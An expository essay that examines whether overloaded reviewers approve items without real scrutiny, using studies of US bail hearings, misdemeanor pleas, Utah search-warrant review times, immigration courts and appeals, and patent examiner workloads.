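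An organisation's records can help show whether reviewers are overloaded or are approving items without properly examining them. Overloaded reviewers should do better on quiet days. If reviewers are simply approving everything, the time per item will stay very short even when the queue is small, and difficult items will get no more attention than easy ones. More staff would help with overload, but would only speed up the signing if reviewers aren't examining the documents.

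## Bail hearings, misdemeanor courts and search warrants

Judges spend much of their time approving other people's decisions. Police need a judge's permission for many searches, and a plea deal takes effect only when a judge accepts it. Misdemeanors, the less serious crimes, make up over 80% of US criminal cases, and about 13 million people face such charges each year, according to the Center for Justice Innovation (2025).

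### What the judge has to decide

An arrested person usually sees a judge within a day or two. At this first appearance, the judge decides whether to release the person until trial and on what terms. A common term is bail, money that defendants lose if they fail to return to court. To decide well, the judge needs some idea of whether the defendant will come back, whether they are dangerous and how much they can afford.

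A guilty plea is valid only if it is voluntary and informed. Before accepting one, the judge has to find out whether the defendant understands the charge, the right to a trial, any right to a lawyer and the likely consequences.

To get a search warrant, a police officer must submit a sworn affidavit that shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the search will find evidence of a crime. The search must be no broader than the evidence justifies. For example, evidence that a house contains a large stolen television does not justify opening small drawers. Judges disagree about how strong the evidence must be. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) cites a 1982 survey in which 166 judges put the certainty that probable cause requires anywhere from 10% to 90%, with an average of about 45%. In a borderline case, there may be no agreed right answer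 against which to check a judge's decision.

### Bail hearings

The most detailed evidence on fast bail hearings comes from *ODonnell v. Harris County*, a lawsuit about misdemeanor bail in Houston. The parties gave the federal judge, Lee Rosenthal, about 2,300 video recordings of hearings, and Rosenthal ruled against the county in April 2017. According to an appeals court's 2018 summary of the findings, the hearings often lasted seconds and rarely dealt with the defendant's circumstances, although Texas law required officials to consider ability to pay. About 90% of the time, hearing officers set bail at the amount listed for the offence in the county's bail schedule and required payment before release. A second hearing was supposed to correct mistakes, but judges changed the amount or waived advance payment in fewer than 1% of cases.

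When the county's own pretrial staff recommended release without advance payment, the hearing officers refused about two-thirds of the time, so they were not simply approving whatever came before them. They were following the bail schedule, which contained nothing about the individual defendant. Longer hearings would have helped only if the officers had used the time to ask what the defendant could pay. In 2023 the appeals court decided that federal judges should stay out of such cases, but it did not dispute what happened in the hearings.

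Magistrates in Philadelphia have also set bail by video link in hearings of a few minutes. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018), Dobbie, Goldin and Yang compared defendants there and in Miami who happened to get strict bail judges with those who got lenient ones. Detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more of the detained defendants pleaded guilty. A careless bail decision can therefore affect whether a defendant is convicted.

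### Three minutes for a guilty plea

An arraignment is the hearing where defendants hear the charge and enter a plea. For *Three-Minute Justice* (Smith and Maddan, 2011), trained students watched 1,649 misdemeanor arraignments in 21 Florida counties during 2010, recorded what happened on a 16-page form and checked the details against court records. The average arraignment lasted 2.93 minutes, and more than four in five were over within three minutes.

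Almost 70% of defendants pleaded guilty or no contest at this hearing, and 66% had no lawyer. Judges told most unrepresented defendants in open court that they had a right to counsel, but only about a third of the time explained why a lawyer might be useful. Judges directly told fewer than half of those pleading guilty which rights they were giving up. A video or form sometimes gave the same information. Some of the forms, which bailiffs handed out at the courtroom door, had a title about agreeing to give up legal services.

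The report's publisher, an association of defence lawyers, has an interest in concluding that defendants need more lawyers. More than half of the cases came from four counties. Neither fact is likely to have distorted the timings much, and the timings are also close to the pace in Detroit. Court statistics from around the same time showed that one judge there had over 100 misdemeanor cases on an average day, or one every four minutes, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation quoted in the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Justice Is Swift as Petty Crimes Clog Courts*.

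Three minutes could be enough if nearly every defendant were guilty and understood the plea. *Misdemeanor Defendants*, Smith and Maddan's later study of 437 cases from 2022, gives a reason to doubt that nearly all are guilty. In the two south-eastern counties it covered, prosecutors declined to file 29% of the charges that police had brought. Some of those defendants were probably guilty, since prosecutors also drop charges when a victim does not want to proceed. But some defendants can plead guilty at their first appearance, when the charge rests only on the police officer's account and no prosecutor has reviewed it, so a few may be admitting to charges that a prosecutor would have dropped.

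Defendants also have financial reasons not to slow the process down. In both studies, applying for a public defender cost $50 and using one cost at least another $50. One Florida courtroom's form set the lawyer's fee at $50 for a plea at arraignment and $350 for a later one. Smith, Stice and Izes argue in *Rushed Justice and Linguistic Marginalization* that courts' procedures and the way officials talk to defendants make giving up a lawyer routine, often with no check that the defendant understands it.

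### Search warrants in Utah

Nobody in these courts recorded how long a judge spent thinking about each case, but Utah's electronic warrant system provides a closer measure. An officer fills in a template, and the system alerts the judge on call. It then records the time from when the judge opens the document until the judge approves or refuses it. De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained these times for 33,465 applications that 119 judges reviewed between March 2017 and January 2020.

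The median review took three minutes, and about one in ten took a minute or less. Most of these times are, if anything, too long, because the clock kept running during interruptions. Some judges worried that the clock restarted when the software kicked them out mid-review. The researchers found no sign of this but accept that their data might not have shown it. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved over 93% on first submission and 98% eventually.

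De Figueiredo and colleagues then compared how long each approval took with the number of words in the affidavit. If judges were reading everything, longer affidavits should have taken longer. The correlation was only 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. De Figueiredo told UConn Today that this suggested judges "are only doing a perfunctory reading" (*UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*).

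That conclusion is too strong. A few very long times can obscure this kind of correlation, and the data included approvals that took up to 43 hours, presumably because a judge opened the document and went away. After adjusting for the judge, the district and the type of crime, the researchers found that each extra 600 words went with about one more minute. Median length and median time also rise together across types of crime. The last column of the table divides the median length by the median time.

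| Type of crime | Median length of affidavit | Median time to approve | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle, mostly drink-driving | 659 words | 1 min 58 s | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 words | 3 min 22 s | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 words | 3 min 17 s | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 words | 3 min 25 s | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 words | 3 min 49 s | 371 |

Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, so the typical judge was probably not reading every word. But only about half of a typical affidavit describes the facts of the case. The rest is standard language, the officer's qualifications and similar material. The facts run to a median of 465 words, which takes about two minutes to read at that speed. A judge could therefore read the facts properly, skip the rest and finish within the median approval time of 2 minutes 50 seconds.

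The fastest approvals are harder to defend. De Figueiredo and colleagues looked separately at 1,863 first submissions that judges approved within a minute, excluding drink-driving cases. These affidavits were as long as the others, with a median of 438 words of facts, but the median review took 43 seconds. Reading the facts alone that quickly would require over 600 words per minute, a speed at which people can scan for a word but not follow an argument. Near-copies of other affidavits were no more common in this group than among all approved warrants. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time search based on an affidavit of nearly 2,700 words.

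A tenth of these rapid approvals took nine seconds or less. That is hardly long enough to click through the screens, so these judges either saw the application before the clock started or approved it without reading it. Judges told the researchers that they occasionally talk to the officer first.

### Whether the applications were sound

Many of the judges and lawyers who saw these results said that police mostly submit good applications. This is plausible because probable cause is a low standard, officers lose time when a judge refuses, and in some districts prosecutors often check the affidavit first. Officers also withdrew about 4% of first submissions before a decision. De Figueiredo and colleagues accept that sound applications may explain much of the approval rate, but think judges also miss some bad ones.

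The 98% figure understates how closely the judges reviewed applications. Most of the applications they refused were resubmitted and later approved, and when an officer adds missing evidence after a refusal, the application has had a real review. The refusal rate on first submission, about 6%, is a better measure. But if 20% of first submissions were unsound, the judges caught at most a third of the unsound ones.

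The differences between judges suggest that some missed problems. Within the same district, some approved nearly everything while others approved less than 80%. Judges take turns on call, so over time they should receive similar applications. Some officers said they held applications back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If so, the lenient judges received weaker applications and still approved more of them. The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because Utah did not keep the text of refused applications. De Figueiredo and colleagues explain in an appendix that they therefore generally assumed the judge on call had made each refusal, which was sometimes wrong.

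They also read 231 approved warrants chosen at random. Most seemed justified, but several had very thin support. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and got approval to take DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would show. In a further sample of 40 rapid approvals, one warrant, approved in 39 seconds, allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" without naming its owner or a location. These examples show what a hurried reader can overlook, but the researchers did not report what share of the warrants should have failed.

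### How much caseload explains

The Utah study does not test whether judges worked faster on busy days, but its figures for each district allow a rough comparison. The Third District, which includes Salt Lake City, received about 15 applications a day, while the rural Seventh District received about two every three days. The median approval took around 2 minutes 50 seconds in both. If high volume were the main reason for short reviews, the Seventh District's judges should have taken longer.

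Fifteen search warrants at three minutes each take about 45 minutes, so doubling the time for each would add 45 minutes to the Third District judge's day. That is possible, but the on-call judge also handles arrest warrants, protective orders, first appearances and bail, sometimes late at night, and some evenings are busier than the daily average. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the number of warrants as an explanation than against overwork in general.

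Warrant reviews were also short before electronic warrants. In a 1985 study cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, the median length of 84 observed warrant proceedings in the United States was 2 minutes 12 seconds. Smith and Maddan found that arraignments took about as long in small Florida counties as in large ones, but they measured a county's size by its number of judges, and a judge in a small county could have just as many cases.

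The time courts take to finish cases does not automatically rise or fall with the number of cases. CUNY ISLG's *The Waiting Game* reports that filings fell between 2016 and 2024 in ten US jurisdictions, while both felony and misdemeanor cases took longer to finish. These figures don't measure how much time courts spent considering each case, and the pandemic disrupted courts during those years.

### Why a judge might not refuse

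A judge who approves a bad warrant will probably never find out. The suspect doesn't know about the application, so cannot oppose it. Judges do not routinely learn whether the search found anything. A defendant can later ask the trial court to exclude the evidence, but in a study of 7,500 cases in three states, requests to exclude physical evidence succeeded in only 0.69% of cases. Even when a court finds a warrant invalid, it can often admit the evidence if the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

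Refusing a warrant is more trouble for a judge than approving one. The Utah system fills in most of an approved warrant automatically, while a judge who refuses has to give a reason to an officer they will probably deal with again. Refusals took a median of nearly seven minutes, though some of the extra time is because doubtful applications need more thought. Signal detection theory predicts that when refusing is more trouble than approving, a reviewer will demand strong evidence before saying no, even with few applications to read.

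De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest random audits by other judges and regular information about what searches found. They report that judges were shocked to hear that any review took less than a minute, so showing judges their own review times might help. They also propose more funding for judges, but that would do less if the incentives stayed the same.

### Courts that manage people

*The Process Is the Punishment* (1979), by the political scientist Malcolm Feeley, questions whether lower-court hearings are mainly about deciding facts. In the court he studied in New Haven, Connecticut, none of about 1,600 defendants had a jury trial. Feeley argued that for most of them the real penalty was the process itself, with its lost wages, repeated court dates and legal fees. Pleading guilty often cost less than fighting the charge, even for someone with a defence. Feeley also found that a less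 busy Connecticut court handled cases in much the same way, so heavy caseloads could not be the main explanation.

Issa Kohler-Hausmann studied New York City's misdemeanor courts in *Misdemeanorland* (2018), after the police began making far more arrests for minor offences. Kohler-Hausmann found that the courts spent little effort on establishing whether defendants had committed the offence. Instead, officials kept records of their encounters with defendants, made them return repeatedly or complete programmes, and judged them by how they behaved. The share of cases ending in conviction fell as arrests rose, which would not have happened if the courts had simply approved whatever the police sent. Provisional dismissals let the courts clear cases while keeping some control over defendants.

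If Feeley and Kohler-Hausmann are right, a three-minute plea hearing is more like the mortgage affidavits than an overloaded loan officer's decision, because the procedure does not call for much examination. This explanation fits the Florida arraignments well, but it fits warrants less well because a warrant application involves no defendant to manage and the judge's only task is to assess the evidence.

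### Adding a lawyer

Smith and Maddan's study of 2022 cases found that defendants who received a court-appointed lawyer later in the process were less likely to enter a diversion programme, which can end a case without a conviction, and more likely to miss a court date. Smith and Maddan attribute these results to the delay, but some defendants could have got lawyers late because they missed hearings. Some homeless defendants in the smaller county never had a fair chance to appear, because the court mailed their notices to "Transient, General Delivery," with no address, and then issued warrants when they did not come.

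Experiments provide better evidence. Colbert, Paternoster and Bushway, in *Do Attorneys Really Matter?* (2002), studied a project in Baltimore that provided lawyers at bail reviews. Defendants with a lawyer were more than two and a half times as likely as those without one to be released on a promise to return. In *The impact of defense counsel at bail hearings* (2023), Anwar, Bushway and Engberg report a field experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which a public defender attended some initial bail hearings but not others. Judges used money bail and detention less when the public defender was there, and defendants were no more likely to miss their next hearing, but new arrests for theft rose in the short term.

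The public defenders in Allegheny County gave the judge information about the defendant and an argument for release, which the judge would not have gotten from an extra five minutes alone. They did not reduce the number of cases.

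## Immigration judges and immigration appeals

The US government does not have to provide a lawyer for someone it wants to deport, so many immigrants argue their own cases. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, so its head, the Attorney General, can influence how fast they work, who hears appeals and which judges keep their jobs.

### From the first hearing to the last appeal

The Department of Justice's 2002 rule on appeals, *Board of Immigration Appeals*, describes a typical case. At the first hearing, the judge explains the immigrant's rights. At a later one, the immigrant admits or contests the government's grounds for deportation. Many admit them but ask to stay on another basis, such as asylum, which protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution over their religion, politics or similar characteristics. They must then gather evidence, testify and prove their claim.

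Either side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is also part of the Justice Department and works mainly from the written record. An immigrant who loses there can go to a federal appeals court, but the government cannot.

### Caseloads in 2026

At the end of September 2026, the immigration courts had 3,037,800 pending cases, according to TRAC (2026), a research organisation that analyses government records. In about 2.26 million of them, the immigrant had applied for asylum. The Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the courts, reports in *EOIR Announces Fiscal Year 2026 Significant Accomplishments* (2026) that they completed nearly 974,000 cases over the preceding year, a record. The office's *Immigration Judge (IJ) Hiring* (2026) lists 36 temporary judges and 753 permanent ones at the end of the year, up from 634 permanent judges a year earlier.

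That is about 4,000 pending cases per permanent judge. The average in 2016 was 2,860, according to the Center for Immigration Studies' *Trump II Boosts Immigration Judge Hiring to Alleviate the ‘Chokepoint’*. Hiring can't reduce the caseload per judge much further, because a 2025 law limits the courts to 800 judges from November 2028 (the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Office for Immigration Review Immigration Judge Staffing Issues*).

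Completed cases measure a judge's workload better than pending cases, which take little time until they are scheduled. There were roughly 700 judges on average during the year, and each completed about 1,400 cases on average. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that leaves about 85 minutes per case for all hearings, the decision and the paperwork. In 2018, judges averaged 678 cases, or nearly three hours per case. Contested cases get more time than average because many other cases end without a full hearing.

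The Associated Press' *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (2026) describes how the courts sped up partly through "mega" hearings, which are sessions of preliminary hearings with more than 50 cases on one judge's schedule. The courts held over 1,300 of them in June 2026, nearly three times as many as in June 2025. A judge in Harlingen, Texas, had about 90 cases in one day, and most took less than five minutes. The judge refused several requests for more time to prepare, including one from a man who had already filed more than 1,500 pages of evidence.

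Five minutes can be enough to set the next hearing date, but judges also use these sessions to order the deportation of people who do not appear. A judge in Utah with 159 cases read out a dozen absentees' names, said that each had received proper notice and ordered them all removed. A judge can issue such an order without deciding whether the person has a good asylum claim.

Many immigrants now get little more than a month's notice of their hearings, down from about six months, and record numbers are failing to appear. A crowded schedule can therefore lead to more deportation orders even if judges remain as careful as before. Some people may also stay away because they fear arrest at the courthouse.

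### The 700-case quota

In 2018 the Justice Department told immigration judges to complete at least 700 cases a year. Judges who completed 560 to 700 would be rated as needing improvement, and those who completed fewer than 560 would be rated unsatisfactory, according to TheBlaze's *Department of Justice sets new quotas for immigration judges* (2018). The target was slightly above the average at the time. The director of the courts said the measures would encourage efficiency while protecting judges' discretion, but the judges' union objected.

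The quota took effect on October 1, 2018 and ended in October 2021, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ announces it will evaluate immigration judges*. A September 2025 memo formally replaced the 2018 policy. It set performance targets for whole courts but did not bring back targets for individual judges, according to the project's *EOIR issues policy memorandum 25-47 specifying agency adjudication priorities*.

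Judges in 2026 nevertheless completed about twice as many cases as the old quota required. Part of the increase came from quick cases, such as those in which the person did not appear. But judges have reason to worry about their jobs even without a personal quota. The government fired nearly 100 of them in 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (2026), and two courts had no judges left. The hiring figures imply that 193 permanent judges left for any reason between October 2025 and September 2026, including any fired in the last months of 2025. Katz's *Deportations Are Spiking. Judges Say Their Hands Are Being Forced* (2026) reports that judges believe the firings are influencing decisions. At least one fired judge is challenging the dismissal, and a court allowed the case to proceed in December 2026, according to Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s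 Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026).

If judges expect to lose their jobs for ruling in favour of immigrants, they lack real authority to refuse the government's request, and more time per case would not give it to them.

Some instructions also shortened the process directly. In a May 2025 email, a supervisor wrote that judges should give oral decisions in the session where testimony ended, and that government lawyers could ask aloud for a dismissal and get an immediate ruling without further paperwork. The office later withdrew the email, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR acting deputy director withdraws a May 30, 2025 email*. A dismissal can hurt the immigrant because it can end the case before the judge hears the asylum claim, and the government may then try a faster form of deportation that does not involve a judge.

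In the year to September 2026, 84.4% of completed cases ended in an order to leave the country, including orders that let people depart voluntarily. It is hard to say how much the caseload contributed to this rate, because the government replaced many judges over the same period, recruiting partly through a social media campaign for "deportation judges" (Axios' *Inside Trump's purge of U.S. immigration courts* (2026)). It also changed the courts' policies and gave people less notice of hearings.

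### Why asylum judges disagree

Large differences between judges existed long before these changes. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 asylum decisions by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. If the two judges received similar cases, at least 83 of every 100 applicants would have got a different result from the other judge. Many of those decisions must have been wrong, unless the law permits both answers.

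Variation like this does not by itself show that judges are overloaded. Judges in the same courthouse draw cases from the same queue, so a shared heavy caseload cannot explain why one grants so many more claims than another. Both could have studied every file carefully and differed in how readily they believed applicants.

Overload could still widen the differences between judges if they rely more on first impressions when hurried. A test would need to follow the same judges as their caseloads change and check whether their decisions on similar claims move further apart.

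### Streamlining the appeals board

The Board of Immigration Appeals had 18,054 pending cases in 1992 and 57,597 in September 2001. It had grown from five members to 23 authorised positions, though not all were filled. Until 1999, a panel of three members normally decided each appeal. The department then began allowing a single member to uphold some decisions with a standard statement that gave no reasons, a practice called affirmance without opinion. A member who thought the judge had reached the wrong result, or that the decision needed explaining, had to send the case to a three-member panel.

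In February 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft proposed that a single Board member normally decide each appeal. He also planned to cut the Board to 11 members once it had cleared the backlog, and said productivity would help determine who stayed. The rule took effect on September 25, 2002. It let single members write short opinions and return cases to the judge, and reserved panels of three for harder cases. It also required members to accept a judge's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong.

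Most of the early figures in the table come from the Los Angeles Times article *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* (January 2003). The last two rows come from the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *BIA Restructuring and Streamlining Procedures* (2006), a defence of the changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions without explanation | 9% (February 2002) | 38% (March 2002), over half by August |
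| Decisions per month | 1,800 (2000) | More than 5,200 (late 2002) |
| Appeals rejected | 59% (October 2001) | 86% (October 2002) |
| Pending cases | 56,000 (August 2002) | 28,000 (January 2006) |
| Board decisions taken to federal court | 5% (before 2002) | About 30% (early 2006) |

On October 31, 2002, two Board members each signed more than 50 decisions, or about one every ten minutes in a nine-hour day. The department objected that the Board mailed the decisions that day and members could have made them earlier. Staff lawyers also read each case first and proposed a decision, so the member's ten minutes were not the whole review. But former member Lory Rosenberg said the Board rewarded those lawyers for speed too.

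The timing suggests that pressure mattered more than the number of cases. The backlog was about the same size in 2001 as in August 2002, yet unexplained decisions quadrupled in one month, soon after Ashcroft's proposal and half a year before the rule took effect. Upholding the judge was also the quickest option, because a member could do it by signing a standard statement but had to involve two colleagues to rule for the immigrant.

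A rough calculation suggests that immigrants won fewer appeals a month in late 2002 than in 2001, although the Board was deciding about twice as many cases. The Board decided about 2,650 cases a month in 2001, and at the October 2001 rate immigrants would have won around 1,090 of them. At the late 2002 pace and rejection rate, they would have won about 730 of 5,200. If the Board had only added a backlog of weak appeals to its usual work, the rejection rate would have risen, but immigrants should have won about as many appeals as before. Members may have decided the easiest cases first and left stronger ones for later. If they did not, some people lost who would have won a year earlier.

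### Whether the faster decisions were worse

The best-known criticism came from federal judges. In the year to autumn 2005, the appeals court in Chicago reversed the Board at least partly in 40% of the 136 immigration cases it decided on the merits. The reversal rate was 18% in the 82 other civil cases that the government was defending. In *Jellal Benslimane, Petitioner, v. Alberto R. Gonzales, Respondent*, Posner (2005) wrote for the court that immigration decisions had "fallen below the minimum standards of legal justice."

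The case concerned a Moroccan man married to an American. The judge ordered his deportation because he had not submitted a form that his wife had already filed with the immigration authorities. The Board upheld the order without mentioning that the authorities had the form.

This looks like the kind of mistake a hurried reviewer makes, but Posner said the Seventh Circuit did not know whether a lack of resources was to blame and noted that the problem was not new. The court later described the immigration courts as "grossly understaffed" and the Board as overworked in *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael* (2007). The 40% figure comes from one court and covers only cases that immigrants chose to pursue, so it is not the Board's overall error rate.

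The government replied that federal courts still upheld more than 90% of the Board decisions they reviewed, about the same share as before. But immigrants were now challenging six times as large a share of the Board's decisions. If courts reversed 10% of challenged decisions both before and after the change, the share of all Board decisions they reversed rose from 0.5% to 3%. The Board may have been making more mistakes, or more people may have been challenging mistakes that previously went unnoticed.

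The rise in rejections explains only a small part of the surge in federal appeals. The share of immigrants who lost rose by about half, while the share of decisions appealed to federal court rose sixfold. The government suggested that some people were going to court to gain time because they could no longer delay deportation through a slow Board appeal. The surge also left federal appeals judges with less time for other cases.

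When a federal court upholds a decision, that does not prove the Board reviewed it properly. In *Marwan Youssef Albathani v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (Lynch, 2003), the court reviewed a Lebanese man's asylum claim that the Board had rejected without explanation. Lynch wrote that nobody could review the hearing record in ten minutes, and the court itself had needed considerably more than a day to review the case. But the court refused to conclude from workload figures alone that Board members were skipping the required review, and said any failure in this case would have been harmless because the evidence supported the result.

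The department's main defence was that most appeals had little merit and that delay also did harm. Cases routinely took more than two years, and some took more than five. The delay left people with good claims in uncertainty and gave people with bad claims a reason to appeal just to stay longer. Quick rejections could therefore discourage weak appeals and free members to concentrate on difficult ones. Halving the backlog benefited people waiting for a deserved answer.

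The evidence that most appeals were weak is less convincing. The department cited Michael Heilman, a former member who had reviewed over 100,000 appeals in about 15 years and thought the overwhelming majority of judges' decisions were correct. That is about 27 appeals per working day, or less than 20 minutes each. Heilman may have been right, but at that speed he could also have missed mistakes. Independent reviewers could have tested this better by rechecking a random sample of rejected appeals without a time limit.

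### Fifty guilty pleas at once

Some people who cross the border illegally also face criminal charges in ordinary federal courts. Under a programme called Operation Streamline, the court in Tucson, Arizona, brought 50 to 100 defendants a day before a single judge, who handled their first appearance, guilty plea and sentence in one hearing. Noonan (2009) reports in the appeals court opinion *United States v. Roblero-Solis* that the Tucson court had processed 25,000 cases in twelve months.

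Each defendant met a lawyer that morning. At the hearing, the judge explained their rights to them as a group and asked whether they understood. The official record gives their answer as a "General yes." They then pleaded guilty one by one, but the judge again questioned them as a group about whether they had committed the offence.

Federal rules require a judge to address a defendant personally before accepting a guilty plea. Noonan held that the group questioning broke this rule, because no judge could tell whether every person in a group of 47 or 50 had answered. The court still upheld the convictions of all six defendants in the appeal. It found that their lawyer had not properly preserved the objection, so they had to show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty under the correct procedure, which none had tried to do.

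The court adopted group questioning because of its caseload, but it could still have questioned defendants individually. At three minutes each, about the length of a misdemeanor arraignment in Florida, 50 defendants would take two and a half hours and 100 would take five, plus time for interpretation. Judges rotated weekly, and each worked on these cases full time during their week. Even a rested judge with the whole day available could not have noticed one confused defendant who stayed silent during group questioning.

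Later Ninth Circuit rulings differed on what should happen when a court broke the rule. *USA v. Ameyalli Escamilla-Roja* (2011) upheld a conviction from a hearing with 67 defendants because separate explanations would not have changed the defendant's plea. In *United States v. Arqueta-Ramos* (2013), the judge had questioned defendants in groups of five. The appeals court said judges could explain rights to everyone at once but had to check each person's understanding individually. This time the government had to prove that the defendant would have pleaded guilty anyway. It could not, so the court threw out the conviction.

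## Patent examiners and appeal judges when workloads change

Busy reviewers usually get different cases from other reviewers. A hospital's busiest doctors may have its sickest patients, and a manager may send the hardest files to the best staff. Following one institution over the years does not solve the problem, because its cases change too. Suppose an appeals court reverses 15 of 100 rulings, and a new law then brings in 100 weaker appeals, of which five succeed. The reversal rate falls from 15% to 10%, even if the judges are as careful as before. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) therefore considers the long decline in reversals by US appeals courts only weak evidence that growing caseloads were the cause.

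Few courts or agencies would let researchers assign workloads at random. The best substitute is a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes the workload of some reviewers but not others, while the cases stay much the same.

### Fewer hours per patent application

The US Patent and Trademark Office has to grant a patent unless the examiner gives a legal reason for refusing it. Examiners therefore search earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, for evidence that the invention isn't new or would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. Obviousness usually takes the longest to show because the examiner may have to combine several documents. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application.

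The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office gives examiners roughly 10% to 15% less time per application with each promotion to a higher federal pay grade, and enforces this through production quotas. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), used these cuts to study about 9,000 examiners, who decided more than a million applications between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random among examiners in the same technical group, so a promotion reduces an examiner's time per application without changing the kind of application they review.

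The table shows the allotted hours in one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher an examiner's grant rate was than the same examiner's rate at the lowest grade studied. Overall, examiners granted 68% of applications.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate | Rise after adjusting for years of experience |
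|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14, can sign all decisions alone | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Halving the time was associated with a rise of 10 to 19 points, depending on the method. An earlier draft, Frakes and Wasserman (2014), gave a range of 9 to 19 points.

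Examiners also gain experience as they are promoted, which could change their decisions for other reasons. Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of experience from that of promotion because examiners spend different lengths of time in each grade, particularly the higher ones. An examiner's grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell in the years that followed. At GS-14, it was more than five percentage points lower from the ninth year onward than on arrival. Experience alone therefore seems to have made examiners stricter, perhaps because they got better at finding grounds for refusal. Pay rises within a grade, which come with no cut in the hours allowed for review, did not bring the same increase in grants.

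The examiners' work changed as one would expect if they were short of time. Obviousness accounted for 45% of their objections on average, but its share was about five percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the prior art listed in each patent, which suggests they searched less. But that share fell by only two points after adjusting for experience, and the measure covers only granted patents.

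### Whether the extra patents were weaker

A higher grant rate could be an improvement, since new examiners may refuse too much. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices allowed 44% of these inventions. The share was seven percentage points lower for patents that examiners granted at GS-14 than for those they granted at GS-7.

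A seven-point drop is large when most of the patents would have been granted anyway. Suppose an examiner grants 60 of 100 applications before promotion and 70 after, and both foreign offices would allow 48% of the first 60, or about 29. If they would allow only 41% of the 70, that is still about 29, so all ten extra patents would have failed abroad. But the estimate is imprecise. The data do not rule out a true drop of three points, in which case about a quarter of the extra patents would have passed.

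Foreign decisions are an imperfect check because the offices can disagree for good reasons, and inventors who apply on three continents are not typical. The 2014 draft used a weaker test. It found that owners were less likely to renew the extra patents and that later patents were less likely to cite them, but a valid patent can be commercially worthless.

The main objection is that promotion also brings less supervision. Examiners at the last two steps in the table can sign some or all of their decisions alone. Grant rates rose at the earlier steps too, where the formal rules on supervision don't change, but supervisors may informally check trusted examiners less. Frakes and Wasserman reply that an examiner who was slacking would have no special reason to cut back on obviousness. They add that supervision would explain the later decline in grants only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion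 and then gradually tightened up again.

Examiners may also be unusually strict before a promotion. The Office checks more of their work while they are trying to gain signing authority, and it counts a missed ground for refusal as an error. If examiners relax afterwards, they will grant noticeably more patents even if they have enough time for each application. This could explain part of the rise at the last two steps, but the lower promotions have no formal evaluation period.

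These objections cast doubt on the exact size of the effect, but a shortage of time is still the most convincing explanation for the whole pattern. The evidence is strongest for examiners at the higher grades, because most examiners pass through the lowest grades too quickly for the effects of time and experience to be separated. The evidence is also dated, because the Office gave examiners two more hours per application in 2010, near the end of the study.

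Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner the hours of a GS-7 examiner would lower the grant rate by about 14 points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. That figure relies on the larger set of estimates in the table. With the same budget, the Office would examine fewer applications, and inventors would wait longer. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the savings from fewer patent lawsuits would more than cover the cost of the extra hours. Their calculation is rough, and an earlier one by the legal scholar Mark Lemley suggested that more examination might not be worth the money.

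### A flood of immigration appeals

After the Board of Immigration Appeals sped up its work in 2002, federal court cases surged, mainly in two appeals courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Each court's total caseload rose by more than 40%.

Huang examined how often the two courts reversed trial judges in civil cases, such as disputes over contracts, copyright or discrimination. He did not use the immigration cases because their quality had probably changed. He counted partial reversals and cases sent back to the trial judge as reversals, and left out lawsuits by prisoners because the law on them had recently changed. He compared the two courts with the other nine numbered circuits, which received far fewer extra immigration appeals.

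Before the surge, the reversal rate averaged about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. Three years into the surge, the rate in each court was about four percentage points lower than Huang would have expected without it. Rates in the comparison courts stayed fairly flat.

Huang's design deals well with the possibility that the cases themselves changed. The appeals courts had no part in the Board's decision to speed up. Immigration appeals skip the trial courts, so trial judges were no busier and had no new reason to make mistakes. The number of civil appeals continued to decline gently, as it did elsewhere. Reversals still fell when Huang excluded people without lawyers and cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were busy with the surge.

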